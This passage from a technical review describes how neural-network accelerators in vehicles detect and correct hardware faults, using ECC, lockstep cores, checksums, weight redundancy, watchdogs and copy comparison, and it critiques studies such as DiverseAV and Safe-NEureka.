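| B | 1, 3 and 4 |
| C | 1, 2 and 4 |
| D | 1, 2 and 3 |

If A flips, checks 2, 3 and 4 fail. No other single flip produces that combination, so the memory flips A back. If A and B both flip, their effects cancel in checks 3 and 4, and only checks 1 and 2 fail. An even number of failed checks means two flips, which the memory reports but cannot repair. If A, B and C all flip, only check 4 fails. A flip in the fourth check bit would give the same result, so the memory flips that bit, reports a corrected error and passes on three wrong data bits.

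The usual error-correcting code for 64-bit words adds eight check bits, or 12.5% more storage. There are 128 combinations in which an odd number of its checks fail, and 72 of them match a flip of a single bit. If triple flips produced all 128 combinations equally often, the memory would wrongly repair 56% of triple flips and report the rest.

Multi-bit faults may be more common than engineers used to assume. *Aspis* (Schmedding, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites an older field study in which they were rare and a newer one, of DDR4 memory, in which they were as common as single-bit faults. Stronger codes such as Chipkill can repair many multi-bit faults but cost more. By default, a program stops when it receives a report of a double flip in a weight, but the flip need not be serious if the software instead reloads the weight from a clean copy.

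Two separate particle strikes rarely hit the same word. At the storm rate of six flips an hour in 25 million 32-bit weights, a ten-hour drive would produce 60 flips across 12.5 million 64-bit words, and the chance that any two share a word is about one in 7,000. A memory scrubber, which regularly reads every word and repairs single flips, reduces this chance. Scrubbing does not help when one strike flips several neighbouring bits.

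ECC checks only that a word matches its check bits. If a faulty multiplier produces a wrong result, the memory generates check bits for that result, so it passes the check. A faulty address can also fetch an intact word from the wrong place, and that word passes too. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) presents an accelerator for satellites that reduces the risk from faulty addresses by adding check bits to the addresses as well as the data.

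Some designers try to save storage by leaving harmless bits unprotected. In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026), Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues flipped the same bit in every value of a chosen layer in 16 models. The models tolerated this in the lowest 15 of the 23 mantissa bits in 32-bit floating point, but only in the lowest four of seven in bfloat16. Leaving such bits unprotected reduced the area of the ECC circuits by 27.8%. The test was much harsher than a real fault, which makes the result more convincing, but none of the models was an object detector, and the team keeps full ECC on the weights. *SANAI* (2026) stores parity bits in the lowest bits of the weights, which takes no extra storage, but correcting errors during operation would require a second copy of all the weights.

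### Lockstep processor cores

A lockstep pair of cores detects errors inside a processor. Both cores run the same program, and a comparator checks on every clock cycle that their outputs agree. The second core often runs a cycle or two behind the first, so that a dip in the supply voltage is less likely to cause the same error in both. The comparator catches transient and permanent faults within a few cycles after they affect the outputs. It misses design flaws that both cores share and wrong data that both read from memory.

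When two cores disagree, the system can't tell which one is wrong, so it has to repeat the calculation or stop. With three cores, it can take a majority vote. *Timing Fragility Aware Selective Hardening of RISCV Soft Processors* (2026) compares the two approaches on a small processor, applying each only to the most sensitive parts. Duplication added 23% to the area and 9% to the power consumption, while triplication added 58% and 22%. Duplication also made more errors visible (0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.18 for triplication), because a majority vote often corrects an error without reporting it. A voter should therefore log every disagreement. Otherwise, a permanent fault in one copy could go undetected for months, until a second copy failed.

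### Self-tests, sensors and the safety processor

A built-in self-test feeds known patterns into a circuit and compares the results with the correct answers. At start-up it can test almost the whole chip, because nothing else is running. During operation it has to test one block at a time, usually while that block is idle. A 2-millisecond test that runs every 100 milliseconds uses 2% of the block's time and finds any permanent fault it covers within about 102 milliseconds, which is fast enough for the earlier example.

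Self-tests miss transient faults and many intermittent ones, such as the recurring fault in the ByteDance GPU. They are most useful for finding permanent damage and for checking the other monitors. For example, a test can write a word with one deliberately wrong bit and see whether the ECC circuit reports it. Tests like this find the latent faults that ISO 26262 limits.

Some accelerators can keep working after a self-test finds a broken multiplier. Tedeschi and colleagues describe FSA, a design that sets the broken unit's contribution to zero while a spare unit recalculates the missing product. Its designers estimate that it needs 3.1% more area and up to 20% more running time. Another design tests its multipliers whenever they are idle, but a busy network leaves them little idle time, so thorough testing would require slowing the network.

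Sensors can detect conditions that can cause errors before an error occurs. A voltage dip can last only nanoseconds, so a voltage sensor has to respond within a few clock cycles. The chip can then slow its clock until the voltage recovers. Temperature changes more slowly, so a temperature sensor has more time to respond. A common ageing sensor is a ring of logic gates around which a signal travels, taking longer to complete a lap as the transistors wear. This sensor might reveal the kind of wear that Zheng and colleagues suspect in ByteDance's GPUs, but only if the damaged circuit ages in the same way as the ring. These sensors need little chip area, but they cannot detect a particle strike, or a manufacturing defect that causes errors under normal conditions.

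Many vehicle chips send all these alarms to a separate safety processor, often a lockstep pair with its own clock and power supply. It keeps running if the main processors freeze, and it can restart a block or signal to the rest of the vehicle that the computer is unreliable. It should also count corrected errors, because a single repaired bit flip is probably a particle strike, but ten at the same address suggest permanent damage.

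| Protection | What it catches | What it misses | Time to detect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | One flip in a group | Two flips | Next read | One bit per group |
| SEC-DED memory | One flip (repaired), two flips (reported) | Many triple flips, wrong results stored correctly | Next read | 12.5% more storage |
| Lockstep cores | Differences between the cores | Faults and wrong data common to both | A few clock cycles | A second core |
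| Self-test | Permanent faults | Transient and many intermittent faults | Until the next test | Time out of service |
| Sensors | Dangerous voltage, heat or wear | Particle strikes, many defects | Nanoseconds for voltage, months for wear | A small area |

### The Arm Ethos-U55 and the ASIL targets

In *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues measured how much protection a commercial accelerator for small embedded devices needs. Using the chip's circuit description, they simulated more than two million faults for each of three networks, two image classifiers and a speech recogniser. Each simulation flipped the bit in one flip-flop and then ran the network to the end. They counted a fault as silent corruption if it changed a classifier's top answer or made the speech recogniser's transcription worse. They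 left out the memories, which they assumed had ECC or parity.

To set a target, the team gave the accelerator a share of the whole chip's FIT limit in proportion to its area. For ASIL D the chip's limit is 10 FIT. The accelerator comes in four sizes, with shares of 12% to 27%, so its limit is 1.2 to 2.7 FIT. At 0.3 milliseconds per run, 1.2 FIT allows

1.2 × 10^−9 × 0.0003 / 3600 = 10^−16

corruptions per run. The paper prints FIT limits ten times stricter than these, but its limits per run match the figures here.

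All four sizes met the targets for ASIL B and C but missed the one for ASIL D. (The paper's introduction gives the corruption rate as below 10^−16 per run, but the results section gives it as at or above that value, and only the latter is consistent with a miss.) The result depends heavily on the assumed area. If the smallest version took up 1% of the chip, its limit would be 12 times lower. The flip rates include only flips caused by alpha particles, which come from traces of radioactive material in the chip and its packaging. Neutrons from cosmic rays would increase these rates.

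A block's size did not reliably predict its vulnerability. The traversal unit, which controls the order in which data reach the multipliers, was the most vulnerable block. The activation unit has almost the same area but caused far fewer corruptions, probably because activation functions mask many errors. Protecting the most vulnerable blocks first therefore adds much less overhead than protecting every block.

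| Protection | Added area | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Missed |
| Every block duplicated | About 100% | Met |
| Hardened flip-flops in every block | About 60% | Narrowly missed |
| Duplication in some blocks, hardening in others | 38% or 53% | Met |

Hardened flip-flops have extra transistors that make a bit flip less likely. The abstract gives 38% for the mixed design and the results section gives 53%, so 53% is the safer number for planning. The two smallest versions need only two of their six blocks duplicated, the traversal unit and the weight decoder. The largest needs five, so it saves little compared with duplicating all six.

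Tyagi and colleagues calculated the rates for the protected circuits with a statistical model instead of injecting faults into those circuits, and they assumed that duplication catches every error. They also studied only soft errors. The fleet evidence suggests that permanent defects may matter more, and hardened flip-flops don't correct the errors a broken multiplier produces.

### Switching redundancy on and off

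The Safe-NEureka accelerator reduces the overhead of duplication by duplicating only critical work. Its 16 processing elements form two halves, which work on different parts of a layer in performance mode. In redundancy mode, both halves calculate the same part, one of them a clock cycle later, and a checker compares the results before they reach memory. If the results differ, the accelerator calculates that part again. The small controller has three copies with a majority vote in both modes, and ECC protects the link to memory.

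Tedeschi and colleagues tested the design at the level of individual logic gates. For each of two types of layer, they injected 100,000 random faults into the original accelerator and 100,000 into Safe-NEureka in redundancy mode, one fault per run. The original accelerator wrote a wrong result to memory in 6.5% to 7.6% of runs, compared with 0.20% to 0.25% for Safe-NEureka, which corrected every error it detected. Most of the remaining failures came from faults in the voters and the ECC circuits.

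The samples are too large for chance to explain the improvement. If accelerator faults caused 60 FIT of silent corruption, a reduction of this size would leave about 2 FIT. But a wrong result in memory does not always change a network's answer, so these percentages cannot be compared with the corruption rates for whole networks.

Another 100,000 injections targeted an unprotected version of the controller. Most of the faults that had an effect produced wrong results, and few made the accelerator hang. For example, a corrupted counter could end a loop early. The accelerator would then skip part of the calculation but appear to finish normally, so a watchdog timer would miss the fault.

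| Measure | Performance mode | Redundancy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput compared with the original | 5% lower | 48% lower |
| Energy efficiency compared with the original | 11% lower | 53% lower |
| Time for a small image classifier | 0.94 ms | 1.83 ms |
| Time for a small person detector | 2.89 ms | 5.22 ms |

The protections add 15% to the accelerator's area. In a car, the computer could use redundancy mode to look for pedestrians and performance mode for less critical tasks, although it can switch only when the accelerator is idle.

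The hardware recovers by repeating one part of a layer, which takes 2,430 clock cycles for a 3 × 3 convolution with 256 input channels, or about 5 microseconds at 500 MHz. In a comparison, restarting the whole layer in software halved performance at 2,000 faults a second, while the hardware method handled up to a million. Particle strikes will never cause faults that often in a car's neural-network accelerator, so restarting in software would normally be good enough.

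Permanent damage is harder to handle. The accelerator repeats the calculation until the results from its two halves match, which may never happen if one half has a broken multiplier. The system therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts. The injection campaigns did not test this case.

### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and a checksum can test the result without repeating the multiplication. Suppose a layer has the weights W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and the input x = (5, 6). The outputs are

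1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39,

which add up to 56. The columns of W add up to (4, 6), and multiplying this row by the input gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56 as well. If a fault changes 39 to 47, the outputs add up to 64 and the two numbers no longer match.

The check works because the order of adding and multiplying makes no difference. If **1** is a row of ones, then

**1**(Wx) = (**1**W)x.

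The software can calculate **1**W in advance, because the weights stay the same. Errors in two outputs can cancel, such as when the outputs are 18 and 38 instead of 17 and 39. A second checksum that counts the second output twice would catch this, because it would be 18 + 2 × 38 = 94 instead of 17 + 2 × 39 = 95.

When a layer processes several inputs at once, checksums can also locate and repair an error. A second input, (1, 2), gives the outputs 5 and 11.

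| | First input | Second input | Expected row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Second output | 39 | 11 | 50 |
| Expected column sum | 56 | 16 | |

If 39 becomes 47, the sums of the second row and the first column are both too high by 8. The error must be where that row and column cross, and subtracting 8 corrects it.

The check needs one extra row of multiplications, which is 0.1% more for a layer with 1,000 outputs and 10% more for a layer with ten. Running time usually increases by more than this, because the chip also has to add up the outputs and may have to read them from memory again. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues avoided enlarging the matrices by replacing their last row and column with checksums, which slightly reduced the network's accuracy.

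### Rounding errors and false alarms

On healthy hardware, the two sums match exactly for integers, provided the chip compares them before rescaling the outputs. Floating-point arithmetic rounds its results, so the sums usually differ slightly even without a fault, and the check needs a threshold.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 outputs between 1 and 2 in bfloat16. The format's values are 0.0078 apart in this range, so each output has a rounding error of up to 0.0039, with a standard deviation of about 0.0023. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of their sum is √1000 times larger, or about 0.071. A network that makes 100 such checks per frame at 30 frames per second makes 10.8 million checks an hour. The table shows the expected false alarms if the summed errors follow a bell curve.

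| Threshold | Standard deviations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 5 | Six an hour |
| 0.43 | 6 | One every 47 hours |
| 0.50 | 7 | One every 36,000 hours |

A slightly higher threshold nearly eliminates false alarms, but the check then misses errors of less than about 0.5 in an output, which the network often tolerates. A flip in the top exponent bit usually causes an error far above any of these thresholds. Adding up the outputs before the chip rounds them to 16 bits would allow a much lower threshold.

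The check also has to catch NaN. Every such comparison with NaN is false, so the software should raise an alarm unless the difference is within the threshold.

HAp-FT, another design that Tedeschi and colleagues review, places similar filters next to each other in the accelerator and raises an alarm if their outputs differ too much. Its designers estimate that it needs 2.7% more area and at most 0.2% more running time, but they based these estimates on high-level models, not a finished circuit. Tedeschi and colleagues expect the method to work less well with the 8-bit integers common in vehicle chips.

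### Convolutions and attention

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over an image. Adding all the filters together gives a checksum filter, whose output at each position must equal the sum of the other filters' outputs there. With 64 filters, this takes about 1.6% more multiplications. This check does not work for depthwise convolutions, in which each filter processes a different channel, but each channel's outputs can instead be added up over the whole image and the total compared with one calculated from sums of the inputs.

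Attention, the central operation in transformers, is harder to check because it multiplies two matrices that both change with every input, so the chip has to calculate the checksums during each run. For 1,000 tokens (the pieces of text or image that a transformer processes), this adds only about 0.1% to the multiplications in each matrix product.

Attention applies softmax between its two matrix products, and the results in each row add up to 1. Checking that total takes little computation but detects only errors made late in the softmax calculation. If a score is already wrong when softmax begins, the results will still add up to 1.

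### What checksums miss

A checksum tests the multiplication and nothing before or after it. If a fault changes the input from (5, 6) to (5, 7), the outputs become 19 and 43, which add up to 62. The checksum row also gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62, because both calculations use the same wrong input.

Corrupted weights can go undetected in a similar way. If the weight 4 becomes 8, the outputs are 17 and 63, which add up to 80. Column sums calculated before the fault still give an expected total of 56, so the software raises an alarm. If the software calculates the column sums after the fault, the expected total is also 80 and the check passes. Engineers should therefore calculate the column sums from a trusted copy of the weights before deployment and store the sums in protected memory.

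A fault in shared hardware can also corrupt both the outputs and the checksum they are compared with. In the simulations by Tung and colleagues, about half of the corrupted results became zero. If a control fault sets all the outputs and the checksum to zero, they match and the check misses the fault. Calculating the checksum on a different part of the chip makes this less likely.

Checksums on matrix multiplication don't cover activation functions, normalization or the movement of data between layers, which need other protection. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that matrix multiplication took about 67% of the processing time in Darknet, the software that runs the YOLO detectors, so even a perfect checksum would have left about a third of the processing time unchecked.

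### Protecting the most important weights

Where the hardware offers only standard ECC, software can keep extra copies of the weights. Aspis does this for selected weights. Before deployment, it gives each weight an importance score,

importance = (gradient × weight)²,

where the gradient measures how strongly the network's error responds to a small change in the weight. It then stores three copies of the highest-scoring weights and takes a majority vote before each batch of images.

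Schmedding and colleagues tested the score on three image classifiers by flipping two bits in a weight. The table shows how often a fault made the network misclassify nearly every image it had classified correctly.

| Network | Random weights | 500 most important weights |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 5.3% | 98% |
| Inception v3 | 2.7% | 65.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.0% | 71.4% |

The score clearly finds sensitive weights, but the 98% is hard to explain if the flipped bits were random. In about a fifth of random pairs, both bits are among the lowest 15 of the mantissa, and flipping them changes the weight by less than 0.4%. Such a small change is unlikely to make the network fail on nearly every image.

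Aspis prevented every misclassification when a fault hit a protected weight. A majority vote should do this when one copy is corrupted, so the result is weak evidence of the benefit under random faults. Only 1% of random faults hit the top 1% of weights, so protecting those weights in VGG19 could reduce the 5.3% by at most one percentage point.

The failure rates for random faults look more like the effect of a single bit. VGG19's failure rate of 5.3% is close to the 6.25% chance that two random flips include the top exponent bit. If that bit is dangerous in nearly every weight, storing two extra copies of it for every weight would protect against far more random faults than storing three full copies of a few weights. The extra bits would take 6.25% more memory, while storing three copies of the top 10% of weights takes at least 20% more.

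Networks with one-bit weights have no exponent bits, so the choice of which weights to protect matters more. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) tested two such language models with 10% of their weight bits flipped, a far higher rate than particle strikes would cause. In one of the models, storing three copies of the most critical 20% of the weights worked almost as well as storing three copies of them all, and needed 1.6 times the original memory instead of three times.

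Aspis increased running time by no more than about 4%, compared with 121% to 299% for a simple method that tripled every weight. But the team checked the weights only once per batch of 256 or 512 images. A car may process one frame at a time, and comparing the copies takes as long for one image as for 512. Checking before every frame could therefore increase running time by much more than 4%. Checking every few frames would add less time and still be fast enough if the car has 200 milliseconds to detect a fault.

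### Codes for real-valued weights

A newer approach builds the checksum into the network. *Repair Brain Damage* (Lu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a layer's weights so that the last row is the negative sum of the other rows. With the rows (1, 2), (3, 4) and (−4, −6), the input (5, 6) produces the outputs 17, 39 and −56, which add up to zero. A nonzero total reveals a corrupted weight or an arithmetic error, and the chip doesn't need to store a separate checksum.

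The method imposes several hundred other linear rules on the weights so that it can repair them. When the check fails, an optimization program searches for the smallest total change to the weights that makes all the rules hold again. This usually finds the right correction if only a few weights are wrong.

In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the team protected the first layer and corrupted up to 210 of its roughly 200,000 weights. After repair, accuracy was nearly the same as before. In a larger image classifier, they protected only the final layer, and accuracy remained stable with up to 210 of its 5,120 weights corrupted.

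Lu and colleagues were surprised that the zero-sum rule did not reduce the classifier's accuracy. In a final layer, subtracting the average row from every row makes the outputs add up to zero and subtracts the same amount from every class score, so the order of the scores stays the same. In earlier layers, where an activation function follows, the same change can affect the result.

The tests are far from realistic hardware faults. The added errors were mostly smaller than 4, while a flipped exponent bit can produce an error of 10^38. The procedure also requires a total of exactly zero, so on a real chip it would need a threshold to allow for rounding error. The paper does not report how long the repair takes. A car that keeps a clean copy of its weights in storage could use the zero-sum check to detect the fault and then reload the layer.

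## Monitors on the computing platform

A hardware fault that gets past the chip's own checks can make a program hang, crash, run late or produce a wrong value. The operating system can detect a hang, a crash or a late result without any information about the neural network. Detecting a wrong value that arrives on time is much harder and usually takes a second copy of the calculation.

### Heartbeats, deadlines and isolation

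A watchdog timer counts down and raises an alarm or restarts the software if it reaches zero. Software that is working properly resets the timer before then by sending a regular signal, called a heartbeat. The heartbeat should come from the code that runs the neural network, because a separate thread can keep sending it after that code hangs.

The time limit is a compromise between detecting hangs quickly and avoiding false alarms. A detector running at 30 frames per second should finish a frame every 33 milliseconds. A limit of 40 milliseconds would catch a hang almost at once, but a crowded scene that delays one frame could trigger a false alarm. A limit of 100 milliseconds would cause fewer false alarms, but it would use half of the 200 milliseconds available for detection in the earlier example.

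Some watchdogs also reject heartbeats that arrive too early. They might catch the corrupted counter in Safe-NEureka, which ended a loop too soon and skipped part of the calculation. Numbering the frames can help detect a program that is stuck on an old result but still delivers it on time.

The watchdog can fail too. *A heterogeneous many-core platform for experiments on scalable custom interconnects* (2013) describes a mutual watchdog for a computer made of many linked nodes. Each node's main processor and network processor check each other. The main processor regularly updates a register, and the network processor checks that the updates continue. The network processor can pass the node's status to six neighbouring nodes, even if the usual service network is down.

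Memory isolation catches some corrupted addresses. The operating system gives each process its own region of memory, and the hardware blocks access to anything outside it. If a fault makes an address point outside the region, the program normally crashes, which is easy to detect and leaves other programs unharmed. If the corrupted address is still inside the region, the program reads the wrong data and keeps running.

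These checks work much better for some processors than for others. In *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, Jha, Cui and colleagues injected permanent faults into the CPU and GPU of a simulated self-driving car. CPU faults made the software hang or crash in 73% of runs, and none of the other CPU runs ended in an accident or a large departure from the usual path. GPU faults caused a hang or crash in 16% of runs, and another 2% led to an accident or a large departure. A watchdog would therefore have missed all the dangerous faults in this test. The CPU result may not apply to other vehicles, because this system used the CPU mostly to load and set up the network. A CPU that also tracks objects and plans the route could produce a wrong value in more ways.

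### Error logs and performance counters

Chips record the errors that their built-in checks find, and the operating system can collect these records. Dutto's thesis *Virtual Tool-boxing for Robust Management of Cross-layer Heterogeneity* (2020) describes HealthLog, a Linux extension that collects them and responds according to rules set by the user. A log can help explain a crash, for example if it shows an uncorrectable memory error just beforehand, but it will have no entry for a faulty multiplier that has no built-in check.

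Performance counters record events such as executed instructions, cache misses and wrongly predicted branches. An anomaly detector can learn the usual counts for a program and raise an alarm when they change. Dutto trained machine-learning models on simulated runs with and without faults in parts such as the registers and the arithmetic unit, then built a Linux prototype. A module in the kernel, the core of the operating system, collects the counts. The kernel does not allow floating-point arithmetic, so a separate process evaluates them. The prototype is only a proof of concept because most of the metrics from the simulations are not available on current chips.

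Counters have a more basic weakness for neural networks, because a corrupted weight normally doesn't change the number of operations in a layer. The counts might change later if, for example, the detector reported 300 false boxes and the tracking software had to process them all. If the detector missed a pedestrian, the tracker would do slightly less work, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of a street with fewer people on it.

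| Monitor | Hang or crash | Slowdown | Wrong value on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchdog | Yes | Only beyond its time limit | No |
| Deadline and frame number | Yes | Yes | No |
| Memory isolation | Turns some address errors into crashes | No | No |
| Hardware error log | Sometimes shows the cause | Sometimes shows the cause | Only if a check in the chip found the error |
| Performance counters | Yes | Yes | Only if it changes the work done |
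| Comparison of copies | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the copies fail alike |

### Comparing copies of the software

Lockstep cores have their outputs compared on every clock cycle, but software can run two or three copies of a program and compare their results less often. With three copies, the system can take a majority vote, as with processor cores, or use the middle value if the results are numbers. If the copies calculate steering angles of 2.0, 2.1 and 30 degrees, the system steers at 2.1 and reports the third copy as faulty.

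The position of the comparator determines which errors it finds. Comparing the results of each layer catches errors early, but many of the alarms will be for errors that would not have affected the network's output. Comparing only the final driving commands avoids most of these alarms, but a fault can then go undetected until a traffic situation arises in which it changes the commands.

Healthy copies do not always produce identical outputs. In 32-bit floating point, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting first gives 1. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, so two copies can differ slightly. If an object's confidence is close to a threshold of 0.5, it can fall above the threshold in one copy and below it in the other, so only one copy reports the object. The comparator therefore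 needs a tolerance for small numerical differences and a way to match objects between the two copies' lists.

Timing differences cause similar problems. If one copy has processed frame 100 and the other is still on frame 99, their bounding boxes for a moving car will differ even if the hardware has no faults. Labelling each result with its frame number lets the comparator match results from the same frame, but it then has to wait for the slower copy.

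The comparator also needs protection, since it can block a correct result or pass a wrong one. *Who Checks the Checker* (Rogenmoser, 2026) reports on Trikarenos, a microcontroller with redundant processor cores and protected memory. Radiation tests confirmed that the protections worked, but fault injection showed that the voters were still a weak point.

Some chips let software choose how much redundancy to use. *A Reliable, Time-Predictable Heterogeneous SoC for AI-Enhanced Mixed-Criticality Edge Applications* (2025) describes a chip with 12 small cores that can work separately, in pairs or in threes. Protected registers back up the state of the healthy cores on every clock cycle, so a faulty core can resume in as few as 24 cycles. For groups of three, this is 15 times as fast as software recovery. Rogenmoser and Tortorella report that such a cluster needs 9.4% more area than one without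 redundancy and takes fewer than 400 clock cycles to enter or leave a redundant mode. A car could therefore switch modes several times within one camera frame.

### Failures that strike both copies

Redundancy fails when one cause produces the same error in every copy. For example, a dip in the supply voltage can cause the same error in two cores that are executing the same instruction on the same data. *SafeDM* presents a hardware monitor that measures how much the data and instructions of two cores differ. When the data and instructions are the same, matching results are weaker evidence that both cores are correct.

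Permanent damage can make two copies of a network on one processor repeat the same mistake. Separate processors avoid this but cost more, and they still share the cameras and the software. Using different networks would also help with errors in the model itself. *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (2025) combines several perception models with periodic rejuvenation, which restores a model to a clean state. Developers then have to train and test every version, and the comparator has to allow for disagreements that are not caused by faults.

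### DiverseAV

DiverseAV, a monitor built by Jha and colleagues, runs two copies of the same driving software on one set of processors, sending even-numbered camera frames to one copy and odd-numbered frames to the other. Successive frames show nearly the same scene, so the two copies should produce similar driving commands when the hardware is healthy. The bits in the frames differ much more, so a broken circuit should affect the two calculations differently.

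A small change in brightness can flip many bits. If a grey pixel's red, green and blue values all rise from 95 to 96, each goes from 01011111 to 01100000 in binary, and 18 of the pixel's 24 bits change. In KITTI's traffic videos, the median change between frames was 8 bits per pixel, although the median object moved only 5 pixels.

Each copy processes half the frames, so total computation hardly changes. The copies take turns controlling the car, each issuing the command for the frame it has just processed. Halving the frame rate could make a copy react later, but in fault-free simulations the car stayed within 50 centimetres of its usual path and never crashed.

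The monitor compares the copies' throttle, brake and steering commands. To set the thresholds, the team recorded the largest differences between healthy copies on three training routes, each lasting 10 to 15 minutes. The throttle and brake thresholds depend on the car's speed and acceleration, and the steering threshold depends on how fast the car is turning. The monitor also smooths the differences over a few readings, because one copy may start to brake a frame before the other.

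The tests ran in the CARLA simulator and used a network that turns images from three cameras into waypoints. In the three scenarios, the vehicle ahead braked hard, another vehicle cut in, or two vehicles ahead collided. Each permanent fault corrupted every result of one type of GPU instruction. The team tested all 171 instruction types three times in each scenario, for 1,539 runs, and added 1,500 runs with transient faults, each of which corrupted a single instruction. A fault counted as dangerous if the car crashed or strayed more than 2 metres from its usual path. Faults were dangerous in 31 of the permanent-fault runs and six of the transient-fault runs.

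For comparison, the team tested two full copies on separate processors, and a single copy, with the monitor comparing that copy's commands with its earlier ones.

| System | Dangerous faults detected | Alarms that signalled danger | Processors | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single copy | 52% | 17% | One set | Normal |
| DiverseAV | 87% | 87% | One set | Double |
| Two full copies | 84% | 18% | Two sets | Double |

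The single copy did badly because the controller smooths out many errors, while normal changes from accelerating to braking look like faults. The gap between 87% and 84% is too small to mean much with so few dangerous runs. Two full copies synchronised at every instruction should catch every difference, but the team considered that too expensive to build.

DiverseAV's reported coverage of 87% is too low for the camera detector in the earlier budget. About 8 of the camera detector's 60 FIT of silent corruption would go undetected, and the budget allows only 1 FIT. Jha and colleagues also report four missed hazards in 3,189 experiments, or about 0.1%, but those experiments include thousands of harmless faults and, judging by the totals, 150 runs with no fault, so 0.1% is not the miss rate for dangerous faults. Four misses among the 31 dangerous permanent faults would give the reported 87%,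 but with such a small sample the true coverage could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The team also chose DiverseAV's settings based on results in these same scenarios, which probably makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

DiverseAV's main advantage over the two full copies is its low rate of unnecessary alarms. But an alarm counts as unnecessary whenever the fault did no harm during a drive of 30 to 60 seconds, and the owner of a permanently damaged GPU would probably want that alarm. DiverseAV raised no alarms in the 150 fault-free runs, but these add up to at most two and a half hours of driving, so the true rate could still be more than one false alarm an hour.

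The simulated damage also affected every instruction of one type across the GPU, while a real defect would probably affect only one multiplier. Such a local defect might affect only one of the copies, which would make it easier to detect, or it might change the commands too little to cross a threshold.

*AI-Driven Methods for Resiliency and Security Assessment* (Cui, 2021) describes an earlier version of the work and shows one of the missed faults. A fault in an integer multiply-add instruction pushed the car off its usual path, but the two copies kept issuing similar commands because both were wrong in much the same way, despite their different inputs.

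Cui also tested weight faults by corrupting one weight in the last layer of one copy. This led to an accident or a large departure from the usual path in 42% of 3,072 runs. DiverseAV detected all the dangerous faults, and about 99% of its alarms were correct. In almost 94% of cases, the alarm came more than a second before the accident. These results are much better than those for GPU faults, but the other copy always had correct weights. If both copies loaded their weights from the same corrupted file, they could agree on the wrong path.

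Computation increased only slightly, with CPU use rising from 4% to 5% and GPU use from 14% to 15%. Cui measured only 19% more main memory and 26% more GPU memory, apparently because the total included libraries that the copies share. For the driving software itself, an engineer should plan for twice the memory, as in the published paper. The test network was also very light, so a car whose GPU is already near capacity may not have room for even a small increase.

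### Waymo's onboard computer

*A look under our trunk* (August 2026), by two engineering leaders at the robotaxi company Waymo, compares the company's onboard computer to "two independent engines". The two halves normally operate as one unit, and if one develops a fault, the other takes over. The computer includes a Waymo-designed chip that processes raw sensor data. The computer also shares the vehicle's liquid cooling system. Steady cooling should reduce faults that appear only at extreme temperatures, although Waymo gives no temperature or failure data.

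Waymo does not explain how one half detects a fault in the other. Heartbeats would be enough to trigger a takeover if one half crashed, but a computer with a corrupted weight keeps running and delivers its results on time. To detect such silent corruption, the halves would have to compare results or use some other check, and after a disagreement the system would still need to work out which half was wrong.

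It is also unclear whether the halves do the same work. Waymo writes that they run "full parallel workloads", which could mean that each half performs every task or that they divide the tasks between them. If they divide the tasks, there may be no second result to compare, and if one half fails, the other must have enough spare capacity to do everything or fall back on a simpler way of driving.

Outsiders cannot settle these questions from Waymo's mileage. The company cites more than 200 million miles of fully autonomous driving, or about 10 million hours at an average of 20 miles per hour. Even if the computers had caused no dangerous failures in that time, the true rate of such failures could be as high as 300 FIT, 30 times the ASIL D limit. To judge the design, an assessor would need its fault-injection results, the coverage of its checks and records of takeovers on the road.

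Cui describes computers from Tesla and Nvidia that also contain two main chips each, and notes that manufacturers duplicate components for extra computing power as well as redundancy. The number of chips therefore does not show how well a car is protected against a wrong result.

### Platforms that gather alarms and respond

A platform with many monitors needs software to decide what to do with their reports. *RESCUE* (2019) proposes handling urgent errors close to the circuit, where the response is fastest, and leaving decisions about the whole chip to a higher-level manager. *Holistic IJTAG-based External and Internal Fault Monitoring in UAVs* (2023) describes such an arrangement, in which a hardware manager reads sensors throughout the chip over IJTAG, a standard test network, and a fault manager in software keeps a map of which resources are healthy. Testonica, an engineering company,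 is developing a distributed version for satellites. This version spreads detection and recovery over several layers and keeps the most important functions running on whatever hardware still works.

The *Information Processing Factory*, a research project by German and American universities, adds long-term planning. The project's 2019 paper of the same name (Rambo, Kadeed and colleagues) divides the platform into five layers: the processors and their tasks, the operating system, local monitors, a system controller and a planner. The local monitors can adjust their own processors within limits that higher layers set. The system controller can move tasks between processors, and the planner accounts for slower changes such as ageing.

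Their example is a pacemaker with eight safety-critical tasks and three less important ones, spread over four processors. When the load drops, the controller puts the less important tasks on one processor and switches another off, which saves energy and slows ageing. Later, a monitor finds signs that a processor is about to fail, and the controller moves its safety-critical tasks elsewhere before it fails.

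The example illustrates the idea but does not test it. Moving work before a fault occurs is attractive because the system never has to recover from a wrong result. But this works only for faults preceded by warning signs, which excludes particle strikes and many manufacturing defects.

*From Sensors to Silicon* (2026) points out that even a sophisticated recovery mechanism can take the wrong action if the system attributes the fault to the wrong layer. For example, reloading a detector's weights will not help if its camera is dirty.

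### Auto-Healer

In *Auto-Healer*, Suvizi and Venkataramani (2025) built a self-repairing neural network on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The chip holds four copies of the network, two active and two in reserve. The active copies process the same image, and the hardware compares their results after each multiply-accumulate operation, the multiplication and addition that make up most of a network's computation.

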